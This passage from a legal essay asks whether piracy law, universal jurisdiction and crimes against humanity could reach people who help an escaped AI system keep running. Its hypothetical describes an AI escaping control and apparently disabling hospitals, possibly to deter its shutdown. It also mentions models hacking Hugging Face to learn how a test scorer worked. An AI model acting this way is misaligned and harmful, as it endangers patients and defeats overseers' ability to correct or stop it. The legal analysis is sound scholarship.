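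Some lawyers find the definition of piracy too narrow even for violence at sea. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, discussed whether to recommend a wider definition and noted that this would mean amending the convention. A judge who stretched the existing words to cover a data centre would be punishing someone for an act that was not a crime when they did it.

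### Seizure and trial under Article 105

Article 105 allows every state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, or anywhere else outside any state's jurisdiction, and to arrest the people on board. The seizing state's courts may then decide the penalties. Article 110 lets warships board a vessel they suspect of piracy. Article 100 obliges all states to cooperate against piracy, but Article 105 does not require a navy that catches pirates to put them on trial.

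Other governments can tolerate these powers because a warship in mid-ocean enters nobody's territory. Police who raided a data centre in another country without permission would violate that country's sovereignty, however dangerous the software inside. Likewise, when Somali pirates withdrew into Somalia's territorial waters, Article 105 did not allow foreign navies to follow them. In 2008 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1816, which let navies enter those waters if they were cooperating with Somalia's transitional government. The council could in principle do something similar for a data centre in a country whose government had lost control of it, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution.

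### Four explanations for the exception

After the Second World War, courts that tried foreigners for war crimes and other atrocities often cited piracy as a precedent. They assumed that any state could try pirates because piracy was exceptionally wicked. Eugene Kontorovich, an American law professor, attacked that assumption in *The Piracy Analogy* (2004). The best evidence against it is privateering. Maritime nations used to license private captains to rob merchant ships, often in return for a share of the proceeds. Privateers did the same things as pirates, yet the licence made their work legal and sometimes respectable. Kontorovich adds that piracy was simply robbery at sea, and that nobody ranked robbery among the worst crimes. People in earlier centuries thought war crimes were much worse, but international law did not let every state try them.

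A 2019 reply in *Emerging Voices*, a series on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, traces the connection between pirates and today's core crimes back to Cicero and finds it more substantial than Kontorovich allows. That may well be right as a history of ideas, but it does not explain how governments could sell licences for an act they supposedly considered among the worst imaginable.

Wickedness would be a poor argument against helpers in any case. The engineer thought it wrong to switch the model off, and neither person wanted anyone hurt. The result in the mass-death variant is horrifying, but criminal courts judge wickedness largely by intent.

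Kontorovich suggests a different reason, that pirates acted outside the protection of any state, so punishing them was unlikely to start a quarrel between countries. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *piracy and international law* makes the same point about modern pirates, whose home country does not endorse them and will probably not protest at a foreign trial. The engineer and the sympathiser also act without a government's backing, but they are ordinary citizens living at home, and their governments might object strongly to a foreign trial, especially if what the sympathiser did was lawful there. A government that wanted the escaped model for itself could also authorise the sympathiser to keep it running, much as earlier governments licensed privateers.

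The third explanation is commercial. Pirates attack ships of every nationality, and the Jerusalem Center's article describes how one ship may have an owner in one country, the flag of a second, cargo bound for five others and a crew from several more. All of those countries have an interest in stopping the attack, and consumers everywhere pay more for insurance and goods because of it. This explanation fits an escaped AI system best of the four, because a system that breaks into any useful network can harm people in countries that have never dealt with its developer.

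But a shared threat does not seem to be enough. Gangs that spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, also attack indiscriminately across borders, yet states have not given every country the right to try them. The UN cybercrime convention bases jurisdiction mainly on territory and nationality. In the no-harm variant, there is also only a risk of damage to trade.

The remaining explanation is that no state has territory on the high seas, so pirates there could often escape arrest if only their own country or the victims' country could act. Judge Brown (2013), in *United States of America v. Ali Mohamed Ali*, an appeal in the case of a Somali ransom negotiator, described the absence of any territorial authority as what makes piracy such a threat. By contrast, every server is either in a building where some state's police can cut the power or on a satellite, which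 stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it.

In the example case, the server state or the sympathiser's state may not want to act, or may have no law to apply. In practice, this could resemble the high seas, particularly if helpers can copy the weights to another country faster than the police can get a warrant there. But governments gave up very little by accepting the piracy exception, because it covered waters that none of them ruled. Under an exception for data centres, they would have to let foreign courts judge conduct on their own soil, and the explanation from policing gives them no reason to agree to that.

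### Two ransom negotiators

Article 101 also covers people who never attack a ship. Paragraph (b) makes it piracy to take part voluntarily in operating a ship while knowing the facts that make it a pirate ship. Paragraph (c) adds inciting or intentionally facilitating any of these acts. Paragraph (c) is the closest existing precedent for punishing helpers, because it makes the helper guilty of the international crime itself. Two US appeals courts applied it in 2013 to men who had negotiated ransoms for Somali pirates.

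Mohammad Saaili Shibin worked with the pirates who seized the German merchant ship *Marida Marguerite* in May 2010. He boarded it only after it had reached Somali waters, stayed for more than seven months, and extracted $5 million from the owners by methods that included torturing the crew. In February 2011 another group seized the *Quest*, a yacht with four Americans aboard, which Shibin never boarded. When the US Navy tried to negotiate, the pirates said their job was only to capture ships and gave the Navy Shibin's mobile number. The pirates shot all four hostages as the Navy closed in.

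Records on Shibin's phone linked him to the *Quest*. He received a text message about the capture on the day it happened, and over the next few days he searched the internet for the yacht's value and its owners' telephone number. The FBI also learned from a pirate and from investors that he had planned to invest his share of the first ransom in the second hijacking. A jury convicted him on all 15 counts, and the trial court gave him 12 life sentences.

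On appeal Shibin argued that he could not be guilty of piracy because he had done nothing on the high seas. Judge Niemeyer (2013), in *United States of America v. Mohammad Saaili Shibin*, rejected this for a unanimous court, which upheld every conviction. Paragraph (a) mentions the high seas and paragraph (c) does not, so the attack on a ship must happen there but the person who facilitates it can be anywhere, just as an accomplice to a bank robbery need not enter the bank. The court found support in a 2011 Security Council resolution that called for the prosecution of people who finance, plan or organise pirate attacks, work that is not done on the high seas.

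Niemeyer based jurisdiction over the counts of hostage-taking and violence at sea on American statutes that implement treaties, not on universal jurisdiction. Those statutes apply to a foreigner who is later found in the United States, even if agents brought the person there by force. States could write a similar treaty about AI without first settling whether helpers resemble pirates.

In the other case, Ali Mohamed Ali went aboard the Danish-owned *CEC Future* as an interpreter two days after pirates captured it in November 2008. He first demanded $7 million and settled for $1.7 million. He received $16,500 as his share of the ransom and a separate payment of $75,000. The ship was in territorial waters for all but a few minutes of his time aboard. By 2011 he was a senior education official in Somaliland, a self-declared state within Somalia, and American investigators lured him to an airport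 near Washington by inviting him to a sham education conference.

The trial judge, Ellen Huvelle, limited the piracy charge to what Ali had done on the high seas, which was very little. The appeals court reversed that ruling a month before the decision in Shibin's case and read paragraph (c) the same way. Ali's lawyers had a respectable historical argument. Article 101 descends from a draft that Harvard scholars published in 1932, and their commentary said that any state's courts could try facilitation only if it took place outside territorial jurisdiction. Judge Brown refused to let eighty-year-old scholarship override the treaty's text. The lawyers also argued that Article 105 confined trials to conduct on the high seas. She replied that, on this reading, a state could not try even an undisputed pirate whom it found within its own borders. *DC Circuit publishes Ali appeal* (2013), a post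 on a specialist blog, disagreed with her about aiding piracy from land but agreed with the rest of the decision.

The appeals court upheld Huvelle's dismissal of the charge of conspiracy to commit piracy. Article 101 does not mention conspiracy, and a state can claim universal jurisdiction over piracy only as far as the international definition extends. Otherwise, Brown wrote, any state could give itself worldwide authority by using "the magic word". A national law that called sheltering AI systems "piracy" would face the same objection.

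Ali then went to trial. One issue in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Ali Mohamed Ali* (2013) was whether piracy continues after the ship is captured. If it does not, a person who joined later might have nothing left to facilitate. A sympathiser who began paying for the servers only after the attack on the hospitals could raise a similar defence. The piracy charge still went to the jury, which acquitted Ali on 26 November 2013, according to the Associated Press's *AP NewsBreak* (2013). The jurors could not agree on hostage-taking, and by January 2014 prosecutors were dropping the case (Associated Press, 2014). Ali had spent more than two and a half years in jail.

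Juries give no reasons, but *Negotiator Not a Pirate, Hung-jury on Hostage Taking Charges* (2013), from a blog on piracy law, suggests that the verdict depended on whether Ali meant to profit from the negotiation or to help free the captives. Shibin could not plausibly claim that he meant to help, because he had tortured the crew of one ship and planned to invest in the capture of another.

If states rewrote paragraph (c) for AI, it could reach a sympathiser in any country who deliberately supported a system's attacks. It cannot now, because somebody has to commit piracy first. The mental element would also be a problem. The negotiators knew armed men had already taken a ship, but the sympathiser started paying for a system that had attacked nobody and hoped it never would. That makes the case for intentional facilitation weaker than the one that failed against Ali.

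### How often states use the power

States seldom try pirates with whom they have no connection, although nobody disputes their right to do so. Kontorovich and Steven Art found in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (2010) that states used universal jurisdiction to prosecute less than 1.5% of the reported cases of piracy on the high seas between 1998 and 2009. Jack Lang, a UN special adviser, reported in January 2011 that states were releasing without trial more than nine out of ten of the pirates that navies caught off Somalia. Ali's lawyers pointed out in their *Petition for rehearing* (2013) that US prosecutors had not used the piracy statute between 1820 and 2009.

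States have little incentive to try foreign pirates. A state that does so pays for the trial and the prison, and may have to decide whether to let the prisoner stay afterwards, while every trading nation shares the benefit. Kontorovich (2019) argues in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* that states use universal jurisdiction in practice to protect domestic interests, not to police the world. The two American cases are consistent with this. Prosecutors first charged Shibin over the *Quest*, whose crew were all American, and added charges over the *Marida Marguerite* later. The *CEC Future* was carrying an American company's cargo.

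In the example case, the hospital state has the strongest reason to prosecute, and it already has jurisdiction. Universal jurisdiction would matter if the sympathiser were in the fifth country and the hospital state could not extradite them. The fifth country would then have to pay for a difficult trial about another country's hospitals, with most of the evidence abroad.

### "Enemy of all humanity"

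Lawyers have long called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, an enemy of all humanity. Cicero wrote that a pirate was everyone's enemy, and that nobody was bound to keep an oath sworn to one. In 1844 the US Supreme Court applied the phrase to a person who attacks the subjects and property of any nation without any pretence of public authority. A politician or prosecutor could easily apply the same phrase to someone accused of letting a dangerous AI system loose.

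The legal philosopher David Luban defends the label in *The Enemy of All Humanity* (2018), but he would reserve it for people who commit atrocities and mass persecution, crimes so evil that they are everyone's business. He thinks such people have more in common with the tyrants of antiquity than with pirates. Luban concedes that the label can dehumanise people and serve as an excuse for killing them. He would therefore allow it only where the accused gets a fair trial, because calling people to account in court recognises them as fellow human beings.

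Marc de Wilde, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, replied in the same journal that history gives little reason to trust this safeguard. Governments have often used the label to set up separate systems of justice, in which the accused had neither the rights of a criminal suspect nor those of a lawful soldier. De Wilde argues that even people who invoke the label to hold fair trials risk weakening the rule of law.

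De Wilde's argument is more persuasive for helpers. The label would expose them to the danger he describes without making a conviction any easier. Both appeals courts in the ransom cases quoted the Latin phrase but decided the piracy charges on the wording of Article 101. Luban's own test would also exclude the engineer and the sympathiser, because they set out to keep a machine running and persecuted nobody.

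## Universal jurisdiction over crimes other than piracy

Most lawyers now accept that any state's courts can try war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, as well as piracy. A country with no link to the example case could try the sympathiser only if helping an AI system evade control were added to that list. This would seldom be necessary, because ordinary rules of jurisdiction already give several states a right to prosecute.

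### The ordinary grounds of jurisdiction

A state may normally try a crime committed on its territory, or one that its own national committed abroad. It may sometimes also try a crime because the victim is its national or because the crime threatens its security. Gilbert Guillaume, then president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, set out this classic rule in *Separate opinion of President Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2002). Territory comes first because the evidence is usually there, the crime usually does its harm there, and a sentence is most likely to deter people there.

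| Ground | States that could use it in the example case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, where the person acted | The engineer's state for the copying, the server state for running the system, the sympathiser's state for the payments and the refusal | Running the system and refusing a company's demand may be lawful there |
| Territory, where the harm occurred | The hospital state | Neither person intended the harm |
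| Nationality of the accused | The engineer's and the sympathiser's home states | The home state needs a law against the conduct |
| Nationality of the victim | The hospital state, and the home state of any foreign patient | Many states accept this ground only for some serious offences |
| Protection of the state's security | Perhaps the hospital state | Nobody aimed the attack at a government |

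The hospital state has the strongest claim, although neither person was ever there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, a French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch for causing deaths by carelessness. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, allowed the prosecution because the collision's effects occurred on the Turkish ship, which it treated as Turkish territory. The officer had not meant to hit anyone, so the hospital state could claim jurisdiction without showing that the sympathiser wanted patients hurt. To convict, it would still have to prove whatever state of mind its own offence required.

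The security ground is less certain. The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied it in *United States v. Yousef* (2003) to men who had plotted to blow up American airliners to change US foreign policy. The court noted that the ground usually covers politically motivated acts but is not limited to them. A government whose whole hospital system had failed, as in the mass-death variant, could plausibly claim that its security was at stake. Its claim would be weaker if the disruption lasted only a few days.

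A state with jurisdiction still needs an offence to prosecute. In the no-harm variant, the hospital's state has none, and perhaps only the engineer's state, where the copying took place, could bring a charge. Even that state might have little basis for charging a sympathiser who joined in later.

States with jurisdiction might also fail to prosecute. The sympathiser's government might want the model for itself, or the hospital state's courts might be unable to hold a trial. If the sympathiser then travelled to a fifth country, universal jurisdiction would matter only if the hospital state did not request extradition or the fifth country refused it, for instance because it doubted the trial would be fair.

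### Custom and treaty

The fifth country could get a right to try the case from customary international law or from a treaty. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and it generally binds all states. A treaty binds only the states that join it.

In treaties, universal jurisdiction takes the form of a duty to extradite or prosecute. Guillaume traces this duty to Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who thought it intolerable that a criminal should live peacefully in a country of refuge. Enlightenment writers disagreed, including the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, who wrote in 1764 that judges were not the avengers of humankind in general and that only the country where a crime took place could punish it.

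States moved back towards Grotius's view by treaty. A 1929 convention on counterfeit currency asked states to punish foreigners who had forged money abroad, but only if their law already allowed such prosecutions as a general rule. The 1970 Hague Convention on hijacking dropped that condition and required each party to give its courts jurisdiction over any hijacker found on its territory whom it did not extradite. Britain told the conference that it did not normally try suspects merely because they were present in the country, but that it would support the rule because hijacking was so grave. States later repeated the rule in treaties on hostage-taking, nuclear material, torture, drug trafficking, terrorist bombings and other offences.

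People often call this universal jurisdiction too. Three other ICJ judges thought that was loose language. Their *Joint separate opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* (2002) described the treaty rule as compulsory territorial jurisdiction over a person who is present, for acts committed elsewhere. The Second Circuit likewise called it an agreement among the parties, not a form of universal jurisdiction.

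The difference between treaty and customary law has practical consequences for people who help AI systems evade control. States can use a treaty to cover conduct that nobody ranks among the worst crimes, such as forging banknotes. A crime seems to need much wider condemnation to qualify for universal jurisdiction under customary law, and the authorities disagree about what else it needs.

### Eichmann and the power to try those who "assisted"

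The modern argument begins with Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Israel tried him in Jerusalem in 1961 for crimes committed in Europe before the state of Israel existed. The Israeli Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that the universal character of the crimes gave each state the power to try "anyone who assisted in their commission" (quoted in Gureghian Hall, 2023, *Hostis Humani Generis*).

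Lawyers heavily criticized the trial at the time, but it has since become a standard precedent. The legal scholar William Schabas, whom Gureghian Hall cites, considers its position on universal jurisdiction essentially unchallenged. But it is not a pure example of universal jurisdiction, because the court also relied on Israel's special connection with the Jewish victims, and Guillaume set Israel aside as a very special case.

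The word "assisted" means that a state which can try a crime under universal jurisdiction can also try the accomplices. It does not make assistance a universal crime when the act assisted is not one. Eichmann had helped to carry out the murder of millions of people, so his case does not extend to the sympathiser, who helped a system to keep running.

### The *Arrest Warrant* opinions

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It accused him of war crimes and crimes against humanity over speeches that allegedly led to lynchings. Neither he nor the victims were Belgian, and he was not in Belgium. The Congo sued, and in February 2002 the ICJ ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant because a serving foreign minister is immune from foreign criminal courts.

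The court did not decide whether Belgium had the right to try him. By the end of the case, both governments preferred a ruling on immunity alone. Ranjeva (2002), one of the judges, regretted the omission and called universal jurisdiction an open legal issue. Several other judges wrote separately on how they would have decided the question.

Guillaume took the strictest view. He recognised piracy as the only true case of universal jurisdiction and accepted the treaty duty only where the suspect was present. He wrote that giving every court in the world the power to prosecute would risk "total judicial chaos" and would favour powerful states that claimed to act for an ill-defined international community. He also faulted the Belgian judge for citing the torture convention in a case about other crimes, because criminal courts may not reason by analogy. Rezek, in *Separate opinion of Judge Rezek*,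 also rejected letting a state pursue suspects abroad when it has no factual connection to them.

Christine Van den Wyngaert, whom Belgium had appointed to the bench for this case, disagreed in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Van den Wyngaert*. She concluded that international law permits universal jurisdiction over war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Higgins and colleagues reached a more cautious version of the same answer. They went through national statutes and judgments and found virtually no state that claimed jurisdiction without some link to the case. Belgium's law was the exception. But they found no sign that states thought such a claim unlawful either, and a state need not use every power that international law allows it. They therefore called the practice neutral. In their view a state could issue a warrant even for a suspect who was abroad, provided that it

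- respected immunities,
- first offered the case to the suspect's home state,
- left the decision to an independent prosecutor, who acted only in special circumstances such as a request from victims' relatives, and
- confined itself to the crimes that the international community regards as most heinous.

The last condition would defeat a case against the sympathiser. The three judges thought universal jurisdiction covered piracy because states regarded it as damaging to everyone, not because pirates act on the high seas. They thought the same reason applied to war crimes and crimes against humanity. But they were looking at what states had already condemned, and states have not yet condemned sheltering an AI system, least of all one that has harmed nobody. Arguing that a runaway AI system also threatens everyone would therefore not be enough.

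### Competing lists

A group of jurists had tried to settle the list of crimes a year earlier. Princeton University's *Jurists announce "Princeton Principles"* (2001) introduced 14 principles intended to win acceptance for universal jurisdiction trials in ordinary national courts. The text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, names seven crimes: piracy, slavery, war crimes, crimes against peace, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. It also requires states to act in good faith and give the accused a fair trial.

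The principles are not binding, since no state adopted them as law, and other lists differ. Guillaume pointed out that classic law did not extend universal jurisdiction to slave trading, even on the high seas. One document in the African Union archive says that states by and large accept universal jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, torture and piracy. A second African Union document lists only piracy and war crimes under the Geneva Conventions, with genocide as a possibility. The American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law, which appears in Open Casebook's *Universality Principle*, adds "certain acts of terrorism". None of these lists includes computer crime.

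### Why terrorism failed in *Yousef*

Terrorism is a useful comparison because governments have condemned it far more often than anything to do with runaway AI. In December 1994, Ramzi Yousef killed a Japanese passenger by bombing a Philippine Airlines flight as a rehearsal for attacks on a dozen American airliners. The plane was not American, it was flying between two places outside the United States, and there was no evidence that any Americans were on board.

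The trial judge upheld jurisdiction over this count partly on universal grounds, reasoning that bombing an aircraft was at least as heinous as hijacking one. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning. It held that courts cannot add crimes to the universal jurisdiction list by analogy, and that scholars cannot add them either, because their books are evidence of what states do, not a source of law. The court drew two conditions from the history of piracy, war crimes and crimes against humanity. All nations must condemn the crime, and it must by its nature happen either outside any state or where no state is able or competent to punish it. The court found that terrorism did not qualify because governments could not agree on a definition.

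The second condition is open to doubt. Higgins and colleagues had rejected the idea that location decides the matter, and torture, which many lists include, usually happens in the custody of a functioning state. A court outside the United States might well ignore the condition. Helping an AI system evade control would still fail the first condition, and for a more basic reason than terrorism did. States have barely begun to discuss whether it should be a crime.

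Yousef's conviction stood because of the 1971 Montreal Convention, which makes it an offence to place a bomb on an aircraft and obliges a party to extradite or prosecute any offender it finds on its territory. The Philippines, Japan and Pakistan could all have claimed jurisdiction over this count but had not sought to prosecute him, so the United States had to, whether or not the bomb had any connection to Americans. States had agreed to outlaw bombs on aircraft without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. They might likewise find it easier to define one act, such as running stolen model weights after an official shutdown order, than to define "helping rogue AI".

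### What the treaty duty demands

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. In 2000, victims filed a complaint there accusing his government of large-scale torture and killings. Senegal had joined the UN torture convention in the 1980s, but its courts threw the case out because parliament had never given them jurisdiction over torture committed abroad, which it did only in 2007. Belgium, where other victims had gone to court, asked for Habré's extradition and eventually sued Senegal.

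According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), Senegal had to open an inquiry as soon as it had reason to suspect a person on its territory, and then pass the case to its prosecutors without waiting for an extradition request. Prosecutors could still decline to bring charges if the evidence was too weak. Senegal could have extradited the suspect instead, but it did not have to. The court did not accept the cost of the trial, the gaps in Senegal's own law, or its referral of the matter to the African Union as excuses. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

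Any party to the convention could have brought the claim, because the ICJ held that all parties share an interest in seeing torturers tried. Under a similar treaty on AI, a state with no victims of its own could sue a country that sheltered the sympathiser, if both had joined the treaty and accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. The duty to prosecute would cover only acts committed after the treaty took effect in the sheltering country. Senegal likewise had to prosecute only torture committed after the convention took effect there in June 1987, though it could also prosecute earlier cases.

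Belgium also argued that custom obliged Senegal to prosecute crimes against humanity. The court held that it had no jurisdiction over that claim. Judge Abraham would have heard the claim but dismissed it, because he found no customary duty to try foreigners for crimes committed abroad against other foreigners, even when the suspect is in the country. So custom might allow the fifth country to try someone for a listed crime, but probably would not require it to.

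### How Belgium and Spain retreated

Belgium's 1993 statute, broadened in 1999, let victims start cases against almost anyone. Complaints soon named Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister, and former US president George H. W. Bush. In June 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, threatened to block money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. By August Belgium had rewritten the law. Except in cases that international law obliged Belgium to take, the suspect now had to be Belgian or live in Belgium, or the victim had to be Belgian or have lived there for at least three years.

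Spain then had the broadest law in use. Its courts had become famous in 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at a Spanish judge's request. Objections grew as the cases multiplied. According to a student's comment on ICC Forum, a website for debate about the International Criminal Court, the United States, Israel and Rwanda protested, and warrants for Rwandan officials angered the African Union in 2008. In 2009, Spain's parliament required cases to have a link to Spain. It tightened the rules again in 2014, after a Spanish court had ordered the arrest of Jiang Zemin, China's former president, over abuses in Tibet.

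Both countries gave way because the cases were damaging their relations with powerful governments, not because an international court had found their statutes unlawful. Germany has moved in the other direction. Its highest criminal court required a link to Germany in a 1994 genocide case, but a code passed in 2002 dropped that requirement for the gravest crimes. In 2021, as Gureghian Hall notes, a Frankfurt court convicted an Iraqi member of Islamic State of genocide for enslaving and torturing a Yazidi mother and child. The practice that Higgins and colleagues could not find in 2002 now exists, though for crimes already on nearly every list of those subject to universal jurisdiction.

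A helper would usually be easier to try than Bush or Jiang, because private citizens lack immunity and have less political protection. That would change if the helper had put the AI system to work for a powerful state.

### The debate in the Sixth Committee

The UN General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, has discussed universal jurisdiction since 2009. Tanzania requested the debate on behalf of the African states, according to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction*. Hardly any state defends impunity. India's delegate, in the Permanent Mission of India's *80th UNGA Sixth Committee on Agenda 85* (2025), said that no criminal should escape through a technicality such as lack of jurisdiction. States disagree over who decides when foreign courts should step in. Senegal, in a debate reported in the United Nations' *Concluding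 Consideration of Universal Jurisdiction*, wanted foreign courts to act only when a state was unable or unwilling to act itself.

In 2019 a delegate complained that ten years had brought no notable progress, according to a United Nations meeting record. The Assembly has since decided to set up a working group at the session that began in autumn 2026, and invited it to consider how universal jurisdiction differs from "other related concepts", which is still a question of definition after 17 years. The committee's web page for the session lists written submissions from only five states: Argentina, Guatemala, Malaysia, Qatar and Tunisia.

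### Whether assisting an AI system could join the list

A government could pass a statute claiming the right to try anyone, from anywhere, who helps an AI system evade control. It would cite the passage in the *Lotus* judgment that says states may extend their laws to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. Belgium relied on this passage in the *Arrest Warrant* case. Guillaume replied that the *Lotus* judges had left open whether it applied to criminal law, and that the sovereign equality of states now counted for much more than it had in 1927. Higgins and colleagues thought the passage still had some force but belonged largely to an earlier era.

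Such a statute would be a first piece of state practice, and how other governments reacted would matter more than its wording. For a custom to form, many states would have to outlaw the same conduct in similar terms, and some states with no link to a case would have to try foreigners for that conduct. The suspects' own governments would have to accept those trials as lawful. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the ICJ said that a custom can form in a short time if practice is extensive and virtually uniform.

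No such practice exists yet, and agreement on a definition looks hard to reach. States that welcome the open release of model weights will not want their developers exposed to arrest abroad, and a government that hopes to acquire an escaped model has a strong reason to keep the offence vague. For now, a court with no link to the case could try people who help an AI evade control only for a crime already subject to universal jurisdiction. In the mass-death variant, the obvious charge to attempt is a crime against humanity.

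## Crimes against humanity, tested element by element

Article 7 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* lists eleven kinds of act, including murder and apartheid. Each is a crime against humanity when a person commits it "as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and knows of the attack. The article's second paragraph defines "attack" as a course of conduct in which the listed acts occur many times, in line with a state's or organisation's policy to carry out such an attack. Because the definition does not require a war, crimes against humanity are the most promising of the core crimes for a peacetime case about AI.

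Scotland and many other countries have copied the ICC's wording on crimes against humanity into their own law, so a national court would often face the same questions as the ICC. The ICC's judges also use the Elements of Crimes (2000, listed by the University of Padua's human-rights centre as *Elementi del crimine*), which sets out what a prosecutor must prove for each offence.

### A listed act

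In the no-harm variant, the case fails here because the engineer copied files and the sympathiser paid for servers, but nobody died, lost their freedom or was injured. The only listed act broad enough to try is "other inhumane acts", which covers conduct similar to the rest that intentionally causes great suffering or serious injury to body or health. The *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes* (2025) of the ICC Office of the Prosecutor suggests that deliberately leaking records of people's psychological or reproductive treatment might qualify, but stealing model weights doesn't expose anyone in that way.

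In the original version of the example, some patients suffer serious injuries, but these would count only if somebody had caused them intentionally.

The deaths in the mass-death variant are a kind of harm that crimes against humanity cover. The prosecutor's draft gives hacking a hospital as one way to commit murder, if the hacker means to kill or is aware that deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. Extermination, which is killing on a mass scale, includes depriving people of food or medicine where this is "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". Thousands of patients lost their treatment, but neither the engineer nor the sympathiser had planned to destroy part of a population.

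The AI system cannot be the murderer in the helpers' place. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) point out in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that only natural persons can commit crimes under the Rome Statute. Unless a court treats the deaths as the act of one of the helpers, there may be no one who counts in law as the killer.

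Lawyers disagree about how many of the eleven listed acts a person can commit through a computer. An opinion article, Al Manassa's *Nuremberg on the cloud* (2026), claims that all eleven are possible and names AI developers among the potential defendants. Wilmshurst and colleagues find it hard to imagine someone imprisoning a person by cyber means alone. Both accept that a hacker can commit murder, so the disagreement would not affect a trial over the hospitals.

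### An attack directed against civilians

The attack need not be military, and hospital patients are plainly civilians. The requirement that the attack be "directed against" civilians is harder to meet. In the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC trial judges held in 2016 that civilians must be the primary target of an attack and not its incidental victims. Bemba won his appeal two years later on other grounds.

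The example leaves open why the system disabled the hospitals. If it was collecting passwords or computing power, the harm to patients was incidental. OpenAI's models had a similarly indirect reason for breaking into Hugging Face: they wanted to learn how a test scorer worked. If investigators found from the logs that the system had picked hospitals because their failure would scare officials out of shutting it down, the patients would look much more like the target. A court would then have to decide whether a machine's choice of target counts when no human shared it.

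The definition also requires the "multiple commission" of listed acts. On a literal reading, if no person committed murder, nobody committed even one listed act. Chatham House's paper warns that there may be no international crime when an AI application causes harm that nobody intended. A prosecutor could answer that the phrase refers to the physical killings, and point out that judges do not require proof of every killer's identity and intent in a massacre. But the killers in those massacres were human, and the judges had good evidence that they meant to kill.

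The attack must also be either widespread or systematic. "Widespread" concerns the scale of the violence and the number of victims, so several thousand deaths would satisfy it. "Systematic" means organised, with a pattern that is unlikely to be chance. An AI system that attacked one hospital network after another could show such a pattern. The attack can be short. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took a single morning, and Mary Robinson, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called them a crime against humanity. However, a human organisation had planned those attacks, whereas an AI system might act without one.

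### The policy requirement

The policy requirement separates organised atrocities from crime waves. In their 2021 judgment on Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, ICC judges said the requirement excludes people "acting randomly on their own". Under the Elements of Crimes, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. According to a footnote, a policy can in exceptional circumstances consist of deliberate inaction, if it is consciously meant to encourage the attack, but judges may not infer a policy from inaction alone. So neither the sympathiser's refusal to shut the system down nor a government's refusal to raid the data centre would be enough on its own.

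A prosecution can fail for lack of a proven policy, no matter how many people have died. About 3,000 people died in the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election. In 2019, ICC judges acquitted the former president, Laurent Gbagbo, partly because prosecutors had not proved a policy of attacking civilians.

The main dispute over what kind of group can have such a policy began with Kenya, where more than 1,100 people died after the election of December 2007. Prosecutors blamed much of the violence on networks of local leaders, businessmen and politicians. Two of three judges, Ekaterina Trendafilova and Cuno Tarfusser, authorised an investigation in the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2010). They asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values. They listed considerations such as a hierarchy, control of territory and the means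 to carry out an attack, but treated none as essential.

Hans-Peter Kaul, who had led Germany's delegation in the negotiations on the Rome Statute, dissented. He reasoned that an "organisation" capable of the same crime as a state must have some of a state's characteristics. It had to be a lasting group with a common purpose, its leaders had to be able to set policy and discipline members, and it needed the means to attack civilians on a large scale. Mobs and criminal gangs would generally fall outside the definition. Kaul saw no such group behind the crimes in Kenya and felt unable to authorise the investigation, according to an ICC press release (2010). In a second dissent (ICC, 2011), he insisted on a "demarcation line" between international and ordinary crimes and wrote that the case belonged with Kenya's own authorities.

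Kaul had a point, because the majority's test excludes hardly anybody. Any group that has carried out a large attack has shown that it was capable of one. But his own test excludes a great deal. Hansen (2011) warned that a high threshold could also keep highly organised mass violence in other countries out of the ICC.

In the Kenyan cases, judges sent four men to trial in 2012, including the politician William Ruto, whom prosecutors accused of leading an organisation they called "the Network". All the cases had collapsed by 2016 without a verdict that could have settled the matter.

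Trial judges took up the question again in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. They convicted him as an accessory to one crime against humanity, murder, and four war crimes over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro (ICC, *Germain Katanga found guilty of four counts of war crimes*, 2014). The fighters had meant to wipe out the village and its mainly Hema civilians, according to an ICC (2014) filing from the month after the verdict.

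In the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to article 74 of the Statute* (2014), the majority rejected the comparison with a state. It instead required an organisation to have enough means to promote or encourage the attack, and a structure or mechanism efficient enough to coordinate it. The majority thought that a private group without an elaborate structure could qualify, particularly in modern asymmetric warfare. It also held that judges can infer a policy from preparations and repeated conduct, without a written plan. Christine Van den Wyngaert, who had taken the broad view of universal jurisdiction in the *Arrest Warrant* case, dissented and doubted that these fighters were an organisation with such a policy.

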